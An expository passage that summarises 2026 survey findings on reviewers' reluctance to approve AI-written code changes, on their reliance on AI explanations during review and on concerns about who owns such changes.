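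In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said they were less willing to accept AI-written code changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automated tests. The gap appeared for all eight kinds of change in the survey and was largest where tests may miss the problem, such as a change meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. The survey always asked about human-written changes first and then specifically about explanations from a person for the AI-written ones, which probably exaggerated the difference.

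Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what they would need to approve a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2 per cent chose working through the critical cases themselves, and for human-written ones 28.5 per cent did. They were also less inclined to treat test coverage as sufficient for AI-written changes. If they were still uncertain, 43.9 per cent would block an AI-written change and 19.4 per cent a human-written one.

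Reviewers' actions may differ from what they say. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a written comment from a reviewer fell by nearly half as AI-written code became dominant. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as AI-written had no detectable effect on whether they accepted it. However, the developers were more likely to accept incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

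In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers reported using AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. An AI explanation can help a reviewer find the part of a long change that deserves attention, but it isn't independent evidence that the change is right, because the explanation may also be wrong.

Reviewers also want to know who is responsible for a change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3 per cent said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who said so of a human-written change. If the income program starts rejecting nurses on night-shift pay, the bank will need someone who knows what the code was meant to do and can fix it.
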